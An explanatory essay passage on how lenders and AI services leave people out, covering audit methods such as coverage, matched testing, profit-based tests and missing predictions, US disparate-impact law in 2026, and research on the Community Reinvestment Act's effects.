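*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared the mistakes of competing commercial products on 11 datasets of text, images and speech. All the products failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. When one company's product improved, it mostly fixed cases that a competitor already handled correctly, and seldom helped the people whom every product had failed.

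Some inputs, such as noisy recordings, are hard for any system, so competing products can make the same mistake without sharing anything. The study also predates most of today's assistants and measured wrong labels, not refusals of service. Still, it suggests that having several companies to choose from may protect people less than it seems to.

This weakens the earlier argument that an unprejudiced competitor can profit by serving people whom another firm wrongly rejects. The competitor has to be able to recognize those people, and if it buys the same model because that is cheaper than building its own, it will probably overlook them too. But a developer that fixes a problem in a widely used model can improve many services at once, as OpenAI's new vocabulary did for every Hindi app that adopted GPT-4o.

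### How falling costs bring people in

The strongest commercial force in the other direction is the falling price of computing an answer. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on one test of PhD-level science fell even faster. It was about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and within 18 months it was 0.04 cents.

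A fall of that size can make a customer profitable even if the customer brings in no more money. In the advertising example, an assistant that cost $8 per user lost about $2.50 on each user in Asia. If the same quality of service cost one-thirteenth as much a year later, the company would spend about 62 cents per user and make a profit of $4.90. It would also make a profit in the countries where Facebook earned only $4.50 per user.

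Competition passes some of these savings on to customers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes how the three largest AI developers began to compete on price in the summer of 2026. Companies also sell cheaper plans in poorer countries. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go in India for 399 rupees a month, about a fifth of the price of its Plus plan there. That November it began offering a free year of Go to people there who signed up. A company may do this to win customers before its rivals do, so the search for profit can widen access even when a plan loses money at first.

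More than 1.2 billion people had used AI by late 2025, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Most lenders described in the earlier sections would not have offered many of them a loan, but a free chatbot requires no credit record and usually no proof of income.

People can also use *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own equipment without needing a company to agree to serve them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3 percent in March 2026, a gap that is still small but up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most capable models.

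A local developer can adapt an open-weight model to a language that a large company neglects. The World Bank recommends this approach for poorer countries, which it thinks will gain more from cheap, specialized "small AI" than from building the largest models. Free and open models also seem to reach people whom other products don't. In its report on the second half of 2025, Microsoft (2026) reportedly estimated that use of DeepSeek, a free Chinese assistant with open-weight models, was two to four times as high in Africa as elsewhere. But running a model requires a graphics card and steady electricity, which cost money, so most people depend on someone else to run it.

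The gap between the best and the cheapest AI service can grow even as prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that a fixed level of performance is getting much cheaper, but estimates that the price of running the most advanced models has been rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year, as they grow larger and do more reasoning. Someone with a free account can get much better answers than a year ago and still be further behind a company that pays for the newest model.

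The usage figures also give reason not to expect too much from lower prices alone. Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the price of a given quality of answer fell several-fold, and free assistants were already widely available. Yet people in the Global North were still almost 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the Global South. The gap might have been larger if prices hadn't fallen, but the cost of computing is probably no longer the main obstacle to basic use for most people in poorer countries. Lower prices don't help someone who has no internet connection or whose language the model handles badly.

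## How to find the people a service leaves out

Companies' records leave out people who never reached them, such as families that never applied to a lender for a mortgage or people without the internet connection needed to use an AI company's service. These people seldom complain. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge against Facebook over a tool that let employers show ads for jobs such as roofing and driving only to men. It was hard to find people who could bring the case. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Sonia Katyal, quotes one of the organization's lawyers: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

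Someone has to look for the people a service leaves out. Several tests can help, but they need different data and miss different people.

### Comparing users with the whole population

The most direct test is to measure coverage. Suppose a lender mails offers to the north side of a town but not the south side.

| | North side | South side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants | 200 | 20 |
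| Borrowers | 160 | 16 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 80% |
| Coverage | 16% | 1.6% |

The approval rates are the same, but coverage is ten times as high on the north side. To calculate coverage, a researcher needs the number of customers in each area or group and a census count of everyone in it. The calculation doesn't require any applications or refusals.

Coverage doesn't show why people go without. If 40 people on the south side want a loan and 400 on the north side do, then 40 percent of those people have one on each side, and the difference in coverage comes from demand. If 400 people on each side want a loan, only 4 percent of those on the south side have one. A survey can help distinguish these cases by asking people whether they wanted a loan and what stopped them, although people who have never used a service may find it hard to say whether they would want it.

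The test also depends on the census. When the census misses people, a service appears to reach a larger share of the population than it does. If 1,000 people live in an area, the census finds 950 of them and a service reaches 300, its coverage appears to be 31.6 percent when it is 30 percent. Tucker gives the example of Tiberius, the system that allocated the first Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. It relied on a 2018 Census Bureau survey that undercounts some groups. The census tends to miss renters, for example, and undercounted them by 1.5 percent in 2020.

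### What approval rates can show

For mortgages, the data that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) allow a different comparison. They list individual applications with the lender's decision and the applicant's race, sex and income. Analysts often use them to calculate an *adverse impact ratio*:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of a protected group ÷ approval rate of a reference group

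If a lender approves 60 percent of Black applicants and 80 percent of white applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate, but *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) explains that it proves little by itself. Applicants in one group may have more debt or more past defaults.

Analysts can try to compare only applicants who look alike on paper, but the results can mislead if the data leave out something the lender considered. The public mortgage data omit credit scores, for example, and some online lenders use thousands of facts about each applicant. Analysts who have all the facts can still be misled. If a lender's software never uses race, analysts who adjust for everything it did use will find that race had no effect, even if the software consistently misjudges one group.

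Some gaps remain after adjustment. Rouzer cites a New York attorney general's report as evidence that, as of 2023, lenders were still denying mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. The mortgage data leave out people who never applied. They also leave out customers of very small lenders, because the CFPB exempts banks and credit unions with assets of $59 million or less from collecting the data in 2026.

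### Sending matched testers

Investigators can avoid disputes over how real applicants differ by having two testers, for example one Black and one white, contact a lender with the same invented income, savings and loan request. Each tester records whether the employee called back, which loans they mentioned and whether they encouraged an application. This can reveal unequal treatment even when the lender's records show no refusal, such as when a phone call ends with an offer to send a form.

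It takes many pairs to rule out chance, since an employee may have been busy when one tester called. Suppose a lender treats both testers equally in 70 out of 100 pairs, favors the white tester in 20 and favors the Black tester in 10. Even if the lender had no preference, the 30 unequal pairs would split at least this unevenly about one time in ten. So 100 pairs, which take a lot of staff time, may not be enough to show whether the lender has a preference.

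Automated lending is also hard for testers to check. Lying on a mortgage application is a federal crime, so they normally stop before formally applying. An online lender's software looks up the applicant's credit record, and an invented person doesn't have one.

Matched testing is designed to find unequal treatment of similar people. If a lender turns away both testers because a $500 loan would lose money, the test shows no unequal treatment. Investigators can look for this kind of exclusion by varying something that affects profit, such as the address. The Markup did this on a large scale by comparing the internet speeds that companies offered at different addresses for the same price.

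### Why default rates mislead

After a lender has made its loans, the repayments show how well it judged the borrowers. But a higher default rate in one group doesn't necessarily mean that the lender was more lenient with that group, even if it predicted every borrower's risk perfectly.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 8 percent. In group A, half the applicants have a risk of 1 percent and half 3 percent. In group B, half have a risk of 5 percent and half 7 percent. The lender approves all of them, and the default rates are 2 percent in group A and 6 percent in group B, although everyone faced the same limit.

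Now suppose the lender starts discriminating against group B by refusing any of its members with a risk above 6 percent. The group's default rate falls to 5 percent, which is still higher than group A's. Someone who looked only at default rates would conclude that the lender was favoring group B. Statisticians call this the problem of *inframarginality*. A change in the limit affects only people close to it, but the default rate is an average over everyone below it.

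### What 79,251 loans showed

Coots and colleagues compared profits instead, following Gary Becker's reasoning that if a lender judges risk accurately and sets interest rates to match, loans to every group should be about equally profitable. If loans to one group earn more, the lender probably charged that group too much for its risk.

They studied an American online platform that makes personal loans without collateral. Its software approves and prices every loan with no human involvement. The main data covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, including every monthly repayment. The researchers measured profit by the *internal rate of return*, which is the annual rate *r* that makes this equation true:

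amount lent = sum of all repayments, each divided by (1 + *r*)ᵗ

Here *t* is the number of years until the lender receives the repayment. If a lender makes a $1,000 loan and gets back $1,080 a year later, its return is 8 percent. If it makes 50 of these loans and one borrower repays nothing, it gets back $52,920 on the $50,000 it lent, and its overall return is about 5.8 percent.

Lenders generally may not ask personal loan applicants about their race or sex. The platform therefore estimated race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names, to break down the results by group.

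| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
| --- | --- |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Women | 9.1% |
| Men | 8.3% |

By this test, Black borrowers and men got relatively cheap loans for their risk, while women paid too much. For their risk, women paid about $8 a year more than men for every $1,000 they owed.

The platform sets higher profit targets for riskier borrowers, so it deliberately accepts lower returns on safer loans. This policy would not explain lower returns on loans to Black borrowers and men, because the platform's targets for these groups were among the highest. It also lost a larger share of the money it lent to them. If the platform had judged everyone's risk correctly, loans to these groups should have been slightly more profitable than others.

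Another possibility was that Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. The researchers used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to simulate every approved applicant taking the first loan they asked for. The same gaps appeared, so shopping around doesn't seem to explain them.

The most likely cause was *miscalibration* in the platform's model. A model is well calibrated if about 10 percent of the people it gives a 10 percent risk of default do default. The platform would not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute model from the same facts about borrowers, without race or gender. The substitute underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. It was well calibrated for men and for the other racial groups.

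A check on the actual loans gave similar results. Among people who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. Since the platform charges more when it expects more risk, its real model probably made the same mistakes. Regulators could repeat this check at other lenders without seeing their models, because interest rates and defaults are usually on record.

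Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected the errors. It barely improved how well the model ranked borrowers overall (the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667), but it would have lowered approvals for Black applicants by 3 percentage points, raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, and raised approvals for women by 1.5 points. Lenders can't make this correction because the law forbids them to base credit decisions on race or sex. They could look for other facts that explain the difference, such as whether a borrower has relatives who could help in a bad month, but it isn't clear which facts would work or how to collect them.

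The result is strong evidence about prices on one platform, and Coots and colleagues cite other studies that found similar errors in credit scores. The true racial gaps may be larger, because estimates based on names and addresses can understate them.

The test covers only people who got a loan, so it doesn't show that the platform serves Black people well overall. Suppose 100 equally reliable people apply from each of two groups, and the lender funds everyone in one group and a random half of the other at the same price. The returns on the two groups' loans will match, and the test will miss the 50 people who were turned down. It will also miss anyone who never heard of the platform. Coots and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to pricing.

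Within that limit, the test can reveal whether a lender charges more to borrowers who have fewer alternatives, a practice that a profit objective encourages. Suppose two borrowers have the same 5 percent risk, and the lender charges 10 percent interest to the one with several other offers and 15 percent to the one with none. Approval rates and default rates look normal, but the lender earns more from the borrower with no other offers. Courts have rejected "market forces" as a justification for unequal loan terms, accepting only differences in creditworthiness.

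### Counting missing predictions

Ordinary audits of software examine its predictions, so they miss people for whom it makes none. In this invented example, a lender's software can't score some applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Scored | 190 | 120 |
| Approved | 152 | 96 |
| Approved, share of those scored | 80% | 80% |
| Approved, share of all applicants | 76% | 48% |

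An auditor who looks only at scored applicants finds an adverse impact ratio of exactly 1. With everyone included, the ratio is about 0.63.

Tucker argues that this problem is easier to audit than bias. A program can record each time an input the model needs is missing, and the company can count those records without knowing anyone's race or income. Tucker expects the added cost to be modest, because many companies already look for gaps in their data to improve performance. Burnham, in *How algorithmic data deserts exclude consumers*, summarizes the advice for managers as measuring who gets no prediction and treating each case as a system failure.

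A simple count covers only people who reached the software, so Tucker also proposes *representation audits*, which compare the people a system is meant to serve with the people in its data. These audits need an outside count of the population, so they have the same weaknesses as coverage. Tucker would add them to the risk assessments in proposed American legislation. The European Union's AI Act already requires risk assessments for AI in areas such as health and education, and Tucker would add checks for missing data to the Act.

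A company could also reduce the count to zero by filling every gap with a default value, so an auditor would need to know how many predictions relied on defaults.

### Lending to a few people at random

The only sure way to learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid is to lend to some of them. The lender has to choose them at random, because the ones an employee picks may be unusually likely to repay.

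LendingClub's records from 2012 left the default rate among all its applicants almost completely uncertain. If the company had funded a random 1 percent of the applications it rejected, about 3,400 loans, it could have estimated the default rate for the rejected group to within about 2 percentage points.

At the prices in the first example, if rejected applicants have an average risk of 12 percent, the lender loses an average of $40 on each of these loans, or $20,000 on 500. It can reduce the loss by experimenting only with people just over its limit. If their risk is 9 percent, it loses $5,000 on 500 loans, but it learns nothing about people further from the limit. Borrowers who default also damage their credit records.

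Few outsiders could run this test, because they would have to fund the loans. It also gives no information about people who didn't apply.

### Following who stays

To find people who leave after poor service, a company can take everyone who joined in a given month and count how many in each group still use the service later. In the earlier example, the monthly retention rate was 90 percent for one group and 80 percent for the other. At those rates, 531 of every 1,000 people who joined from the first group would remain after six months, but only 262 of every 1,000 from the second. The company would not see this difference in its total number of users.

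To compare retention across groups, the company needs to know when people joined, when they were last active and which group they belong to. A language setting or country is often enough to define the group, so the company doesn't have to ask about race or income. The comparison can't show why people left. Some may have had only one task to do, and asking people why they are leaving could help distinguish them from those who gave up. High retention can also mislead, because people with no alternative may keep using a bad service. Retention data also can't identify people who never joined.

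### What American law covers in late 2026

A gap between groups has legal consequences only if a law covers it. In a disparate-impact case, the person suing must first identify a policy that burdens a protected group significantly more than others. The lender must then show that the policy is necessary for a legitimate purpose.

It is now disputed whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court accepted such claims under employment law in 1971 and under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but it has never ruled on whether the credit law allows them. Regulation B had allowed them since 1977, based on the record of Congress's debates. A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives.

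In April 2026 the CFPB removed this part of the regulation. It argued that the act lacks the wording about effects found in other discrimination laws. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it without changes. The same revision narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and still faces the two lawsuits described earlier. It also stops lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs, which had been one way for them to address a gap they had found.

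Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. Berry reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had ended disparate-impact enforcement (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). In January the housing department, HUD, proposed repealing its disparate-impact rules, which date from 2013. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026), this would leave the courts to develop the standard. People could still bring claims over mortgages, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision doesn't depend on HUD's rules.

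Many state laws also still allow disparate-impact claims, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to keep checking for disparate impact. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on September 17 saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending.

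The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down one of these state rules, recently adopted in New Jersey (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that lenders could comply only by taking race into account, which federal law forbids. The audit by Coots and colleagues gives this argument some support, because the correction that worked in their study was adding race and gender. But they left open whether a lender could find a legal alternative.

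Mortgage data are still available. In February 2026 the CFPB asked for approval to continue collecting them, which would take lenders an estimated 1.5 million hours of work a year. NCRC (2026), a coalition of more than 700 organizations that promote lending in underserved communities, strongly supported the request. *CFPB Receives Conflicting Feedback on HMDA Requirements* (Clark, 2026) reports that NCRC and the Mortgage Bankers Association disagree sharply about possible changes to the reporting rules. By July, analysts were already using the 2025 data (HousingWire, *Analysis shows proprietary reverse mortgages grew 118% in 2025*, 2026).

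The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required comparable data on small-business loans, but lenders don't have to comply with the current rule until January 1, 2028. They then have a grace period for honest mistakes through the end of 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. The law firm adds that the CFPB intends to expand the data over time, as happened with mortgages.

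For now, the data will be of limited use for finding exclusion. In May 2026, the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* reduced what lenders must report. They won't have to report their prices or their reasons for refusing a loan, so researchers won't be able to tell a business with no credit record from one with a bad record. The rule also leaves out very small loans, which are the most likely to be unprofitable because of fixed costs.

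### Testing an AI assistant

Investigators can test a bank's or employer's decisions in the same ways whether or not it uses general-purpose AI to assess applicants. A chat assistant is different because it has users instead of applicants, and its provider may not have their names or addresses.

Matched testing works better for chat assistants than for lenders because no one has to invent a credit record, and a program can send thousands of questions at little cost. An investigator can write one question, add different descriptions of the person asking, and compare the answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did this and found that some 2024 models gave worse answers to users described as less educated.

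A test needs many questions, because an assistant may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it really refuses 11 percent of questions from one kind of user and 3.6 percent from another. With 50 questions for each, the difference between the measured rates has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test could easily miss the gap. With 1,000 questions for each, the margin is about 2 points.

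Investigators also need to test the product people actually use. Researchers often test through the developer interface, which may bypass the free version's message limits, its smaller backup model and its memory of earlier conversations. To compare free and paid service fairly, investigators need real accounts of both kinds. To compare languages, they need questions that native speakers have written or checked, because a clumsy translation can by itself lower a model's score.

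Matched questions show how an assistant treats the people an investigator has thought of, but not how many such people exist. The best test of that is coverage, the share of a group that uses AI. Microsoft already estimates this share for each country's working-age population, and surveys can estimate it by age, income or disability, which an AI company may not know about its users. Surveys can also reach people who have never used AI.

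AI companies could publish much more detailed usage figures without revealing anything about individuals. One method is to add a small random number to every count and omit groups with few users. Suppose a company changes each count by about 20 and omits any group with fewer than 100 users. The figure for a country with 500,000 users would barely change, but a language community with 60 users would disappear from the data. If the language has 50,000 speakers, that low count is among the clearest signs of exclusion the company has. The company could instead print "fewer than 100" for that language. Readers could then work out that less than 0.2 percent of its speakers use the service, and the users' privacy would still be protected.

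Published error rates by language are also useful, as long as developers don't average them. A model that scores 90 percent in 13 languages and 81 percent in a fourteenth still averages above 89 percent. The rate at which an assistant refuses harmless requests is useful too, because a model can do well on an exam and still refuse ordinary questions. Neither figure shows how well a model serves speakers of a language that the developer never tested.

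Missing predictions are harder to count in a chat assistant than in a credit model, because the assistant nearly always produces some answer. A company can count refusals, failed voice transcriptions and messages blocked by usage limits. But to count confident wrong answers, it needs someone to check the assistant's answers. Confident wrong answers may be the larger problem in languages the model handles badly.

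Conversation logs contain some clues that an answer didn't help. The person may ask the same question three times, switch from their own language to English, or stop right after a refusal. Companies could also use the logs to measure retention by language and country, to see whether some groups are giving up. Outsiders mostly depend on what companies choose to publish. Katyal warns that companies can use trade secrecy to keep their algorithms from scrutiny, and proposes impact statements and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

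A company could allow an outside check without handing over private conversations by running a researcher's program on its own computers and returning only the totals. Researchers can also ask volunteers to donate their conversations, though volunteers may use AI more, and more skillfully, than other people. Even full access to the logs would not reveal people who have never opened the product.

An AI company could adapt random loan approval by giving a random 1 percent of free users in each country the paid version for a month. If their use rose sharply, the free version's limits were probably holding them back, and if it didn't, they may not have wanted more. This would cost far less than bad loans. To learn about people who don't use its service, the company could send free trials to randomly chosen households and see who uses them.

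Profit-based tests from lending work badly for AI services. In lending, low profit on a group suggests that its members got a good deal. But an AI company can make less profit from a Hindi speaker on a flat monthly subscription than from an English speaker who asks the same questions, because Hindi takes more tokens. This would count as favorable treatment under a profit-based test, even though the Hindi speaker gets slower service. Profit figures may still help show why a company gives some users worse service.

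Outsiders can learn the most about whom a chat assistant leaves out by combining a population survey, to find who goes without it, with matched questions, to find who gets worse answers. Retention figures and random trials could explain more, but both require the company's cooperation.

| Test | Data needed | Blind spot | Fit for general-purpose AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Users by group, and a census or survey | Why people go without; people the census misses | Good, especially with surveys |
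| Approval-rate ratio | Applications and decisions by group | People who never apply; differences in risk | Poor for chat assistants; usable where AI screens applicants |
| Matched testers or questions | Pairs that differ in one respect | People turned away whatever their group; cases nobody thought to test | Very good, if run on the real product |
| Profit-based test | Prices, repayments and group estimates | Everyone who got no loan | Poor, because low profit can go with bad service |
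| Missing predictions | A record of each failed prediction | People who never reach the software; poor guesses | Partial, because wrong answers look like normal ones |
| Random approval | Outcomes for randomly chosen people | People who never apply | Good as a free trial, but mostly up to the company |
| Retention by group | Join dates, activity and a group marker | People who never join; reasons for leaving | Good, but only with company data |

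## The Community Reinvestment Act: how it works and what it changed

The Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) puts some pressure on banks to lend, whereas coverage figures and loan audits can only show who goes without credit. Congress passed the Act in 1977, largely in response to redlining, after finding that banks have a "continuing and affirmative" obligation to help meet local credit needs. It is an American example of a *duty to serve*, a legal obligation to offer service to people a firm would not choose to serve for profit.

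The act places a mild duty on banks. Regulators examine each bank's record, publish a rating, and consider that record when the bank wants to expand. Bhutta (2008) points out in *Giving Credit where Credit is Due* that the act gives banks no subsidy and sets no lending goals, so no bank has to make a certain number of loans in poor neighborhoods. The act also says that a bank's lending should be consistent with its "safe and sound operation".

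The act covers banks and savings associations with federally insured deposits. It does not cover credit unions, payday lenders or independent mortgage companies, and a bank can choose whether to include its mortgage subsidiary's loans in its examination. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide the state-chartered banks between them.

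### Which places and people count

Regulators evaluate how a bank serves its *assessment area*. Under the OCC and FDIC's *Community Reinvestment Act Regulations* (2026), this area must include the census tracts (neighborhood-sized statistical areas) that contain the bank's main office, branches and deposit-taking cash machines. It also includes the surrounding tracts where the bank makes or buys a substantial share of its loans. The bank can leave out parts of a city or county that it could not reasonably be expected to serve. So if a bank has two branches in Cleveland and lends online across the country, regulators evaluate mainly how it serves the Cleveland area.

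Examiners look closely at lending in low- and moderate-income tracts, where the median family income is below 80 percent of the median for the metropolitan area. If the metropolitan median is $90,000, a tract qualifies if its median is below $72,000. In rural areas, examiners use the median for all nonmetropolitan parts of the state instead.

Because the income cutoff applies to the census tract, a mortgage to a well-paid lawyer moving into an eligible tract helps the bank's record. Since 1997, examiners have also considered loans to lower-income borrowers in richer tracts. Race is not part of the formula, though evidence of illegal discrimination can affect a bank's rating.

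### Examinations without quotas

What examiners look at depends mainly on the bank's size.

| Bank's assets | Tests under the current rules |
| --- | --- |
| Under $412 million | Lending |
| $412 million to $1.649 billion | Lending and community development |
| Over $1.649 billion | Lending (about 50% of the rating), investment (25%) and service (25%) |

Community development includes affordable housing, services for lower-income people, and financing for small businesses and farms. The investment test covers the bank's investments in these projects, including grants, and the service test covers its branches and other banking services. A bank with an unusual business can ask for a different test, and any bank can propose its own plan with measurable goals.

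In the lending test, examiners compare a bank's lending in eligible tracts with its lending elsewhere and with similar banks' lending. Suppose a bank makes 10 percent of its mortgages in eligible tracts while its competitors in the same city make 20 percent of theirs. The examiners would want to know why, but no rule sets how large a gap makes a bank fail. They also consider local economic conditions and the bank's circumstances. Loans the bank buys from other lenders also count.

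The bank then receives one of four ratings: outstanding, satisfactory, needs to improve, or substantial noncompliance. Very few banks get either of the last two, which are failing grades. The OCC published 28 evaluations in November 2026, and only one bank, the New York operation of the Bank of East Asia, was rated "needs to improve" (Newsroom America, *OCC Releases CRA Performance Evaluations for 28 National Banks*, 2026). Over a longer period, 82 percent of ratings were satisfactory and 15 percent were outstanding (Conway, Glaser and Plosser, *Does the Community Reinvestment Act Improve Consumers' Access to Credit?*, 2023).

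A 97 percent pass rate could mean that the act gets nearly every bank to meet its obligations, but it could equally mean that examiners are lenient or that most banks would have made the same loans without the act.

### What a bad rating can cost

Regulators enforce the act mainly through their power to refuse or attach conditions to a bank's application to merge with another bank, buy its assets, or open or move a branch. A poor rating may therefore matter much more to a bank in the middle of a large merger than to one with no plans to expand, which risks little beyond its reputation.

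Community groups also put pressure on banks. Regulators must invite public comments on a merger, and local groups can use the federal mortgage data to argue that a bank has neglected their neighborhoods. Many banks have responded by signing agreements that pledge money to those neighborhoods. Bhutta describes research by Bostic and Robinson, which found that banks increased this kind of lending while such an agreement was in force. Another study found that banks did more of it before acquiring other banks. But Dahl and colleagues found no relationship between rating downgrades in the early 1990s and changes in lending.

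The act can raise the default risk a bank will accept by making some loans more valuable. In the first example, a loan earned 80 − 1,000*p* dollars on average, so the lender refused anyone with a default risk above 8 percent. Suppose a bank that hopes to merge thinks each loan in an eligible tract improves its record by the equivalent of $15. Such a loan is then worth 95 − 1,000*p* dollars to the bank, and the limit rises to 9.5 percent. The borrower with a 9 percent risk gets a loan, although the bank still loses an average of $10 on it before counting the benefit to its record.

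If a mortgage company has already lent to someone with a 5 percent risk in the same tract, the bank can instead buy that loan and improve its record without losing money. But the purchase doesn't provide a loan to anyone who would otherwise have gone without one.

### Comparing neighborhoods on two sides of the 80 percent line

Measuring what the act changed requires estimating what lending would have been without it. Comparing eligible neighborhoods with richer ones gives a poor estimate. Bhutta reports that lenders made over 60 percent more loans in middle-income tracts than in those just under the 80 percent line between 1994 and 2002. Most of this gap reflects differences in income and housing.

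Neighborhoods just above and just below the line, on the other hand, are very similar, but only those below it are eligible. A *regression discontinuity design* uses this to isolate the act's effect. In its simplest form, the researcher fits this equation to tracts near the line:

loans = *a* + *b* × income ratio + *d* × eligible

The income ratio is the tract's median income as a percentage of the metropolitan median. "Eligible" is 1 for tracts below the line and 0 for those above it, so *d* measures any sudden change in lending at the line.

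Suppose, with invented figures, that without the act, tracts at the 80 percent line would have 100 loans a year and each extra percentage point of income would bring two more. Tracts at 79 percent should have 98 loans and tracts at 81 percent should have 102. If the tracts at 79 percent actually have 106, the act's effect is eight loans. Subtracting 102 from 106 would give only four, because the difference in income offsets part of the effect.

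The method fails if something else that affects lending also changes at 80 percent. Bhutta tested for this by predicting each tract's lending from its population and housing in 1990. In the largest metropolitan areas, where the act mattered most, predicted lending fell by 0.7 percent at 80 percent, too little to distinguish from no change. Bhutta also looked for jumps in bank lending at more than twenty other income levels. The only clear jump was at 75 percent, where other neighborhood characteristics also changed quickly.

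The method compares only neighborhoods near the line, so it cannot measure the act's effect in very poor ones, such as those with incomes at 40 percent of the metropolitan median. It also misses any change the act caused on both sides of the line.

### What banks did in the 1990s

Bhutta estimated that the act led banks to make about 3 percent more mortgages in eligible tracts across all metropolitan areas from 1994 to 2002. The effect came entirely from the 23 areas with at least two million people. In those areas, the increase was about 4 percent from 1994 to 1996 and 8 percent from 1997 to 2002.

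The timing matches a change in the examinations. Under a reform that regulators adopted in 1995 and fully applied by mid-1997, examiners began to focus on the loans a bank had made. Until then, a bank could get credit for efforts such as meeting with community groups. Banks were also merging more often in the late 1990s, which gave them more reason to want a good rating.

Bhutta found little sign that the act had an effect in smaller metropolitan areas. Examiners concentrate on the largest cities where a bank operates, and the community groups that challenge mergers are also mostly in big cities. The act's effect seems to depend heavily on whether examiners or community groups are watching the banks.

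The results change considerably if the analysis doesn't adjust for a tract's size and metropolitan area, which Bhutta acknowledged was troubling. Once it adjusts for both, adding many other neighborhood characteristics makes little difference, so the adjusted estimate is more credible.

Lenders not covered by the act followed the banks in lending more in eligible tracts. From 1997 to 2002, independent mortgage companies made about 3 percent more loans in these tracts in the largest metropolitan areas, though the act had no clear effect on their lending before the reform. Their home purchase lending rose about 10 percent in tracts with relatively few recent sales, with no effect in tracts with many. Banks' home purchase lending rose by a similar proportion in both types of tract.

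This fits Lang and Nakamura's theory that a shortage of sales keeps lenders away. Bhutta also tested other explanations. He ruled out, for example, that the mortgage companies were simply making loans to sell to banks, because the share of their loans that they sold to banks hardly changed at the line.

The effect seems to have continued for a few years. In 2004, new census figures made some tracts eligible for the first time. Bank lending grew about 15 percent faster in these tracts than in similar ones that stayed ineligible. After adjusting for changes in neighborhood income, Bhutta attributed 4 to 5 percent to the act.

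### Why other studies found less

Berry and Lee looked for the same effect in data from 1995 to 2002 by comparing pairs of neighboring tracts on opposite sides of the line, and found none. But Bhutta calculated that their results were consistent with anything from a 17 percent fall in lending to a 23 percent rise. Bhutta's own estimate, an 8 percent increase, is well inside that range, so the study doesn't contradict it.

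Butcher and Muñoz (2017) used credit bureau data and found more loans, particularly car loans, in tracts just under the income cutoff. Conway and colleagues repeated roughly the same analysis and traced most of the difference to population. If one tract has 1,000 borrowers and another has 1,050, the second will have about 5 percent more loans even if people in both tracts take out the same number of loans on average. After Conway and colleagues adjusted for population, the effect was close to zero.

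Their own study followed individuals from 1999 to 2017, using credit records for about 4.8 million Americans each quarter. They first compared people in tracts just below the 80 percent line with people in tracts just above it, and found that both groups owed about the same amount. The average debt was $42,520, and the margin of error was about 2 percent of that.

They then compared people on neighboring blocks where only one block was eligible. They estimated that eligibility reduced debt by $425, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Finally, they followed people whose neighborhoods became eligible and again found no increase in borrowing, though this method was less precise, partly because these neighborhoods were already getting poorer relative to their surroundings. The act also had no clear effect on the share of people with any debt, and the results were similar for people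 with high and low credit scores and for neighborhoods with few and many minority residents.

Conway and colleagues suggest that banks partly replaced other lenders. From 2003 to 2017, banks' share of mortgages made or bought was about half a percentage point higher in eligible tracts, but the total number of mortgages was no higher. The shift was clearest in loans banks bought. Banks resold more than 70 percent of these loans in the same calendar year they bought them, mostly to government-backed companies such as Fannie Mae. A bank can therefore improve its record under the Act with loans it owns for only a few months.

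But this substitution is too small to hide a large effect. Banks made about two-thirds of the mortgages in the data. If they had lent 8 percent more and other lenders had lent the same amount as before, the banks' share would have risen by about 1.7 percentage points, more than three times the change that Conway and colleagues found. The act seems to have influenced banks themselves much less after 2003 than in the late 1990s.

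Conway and colleagues cite two other studies with broadly similar findings. Brevoort (2022) found that banks bought more loans in eligible areas but did not make more. Ding and Nakamura (2021) found that banks made fewer loans in parts of the Philadelphia area that had lost their eligibility, and that mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration filled part of the gap. Some borrowers apparently depended on the act, at least in that area.

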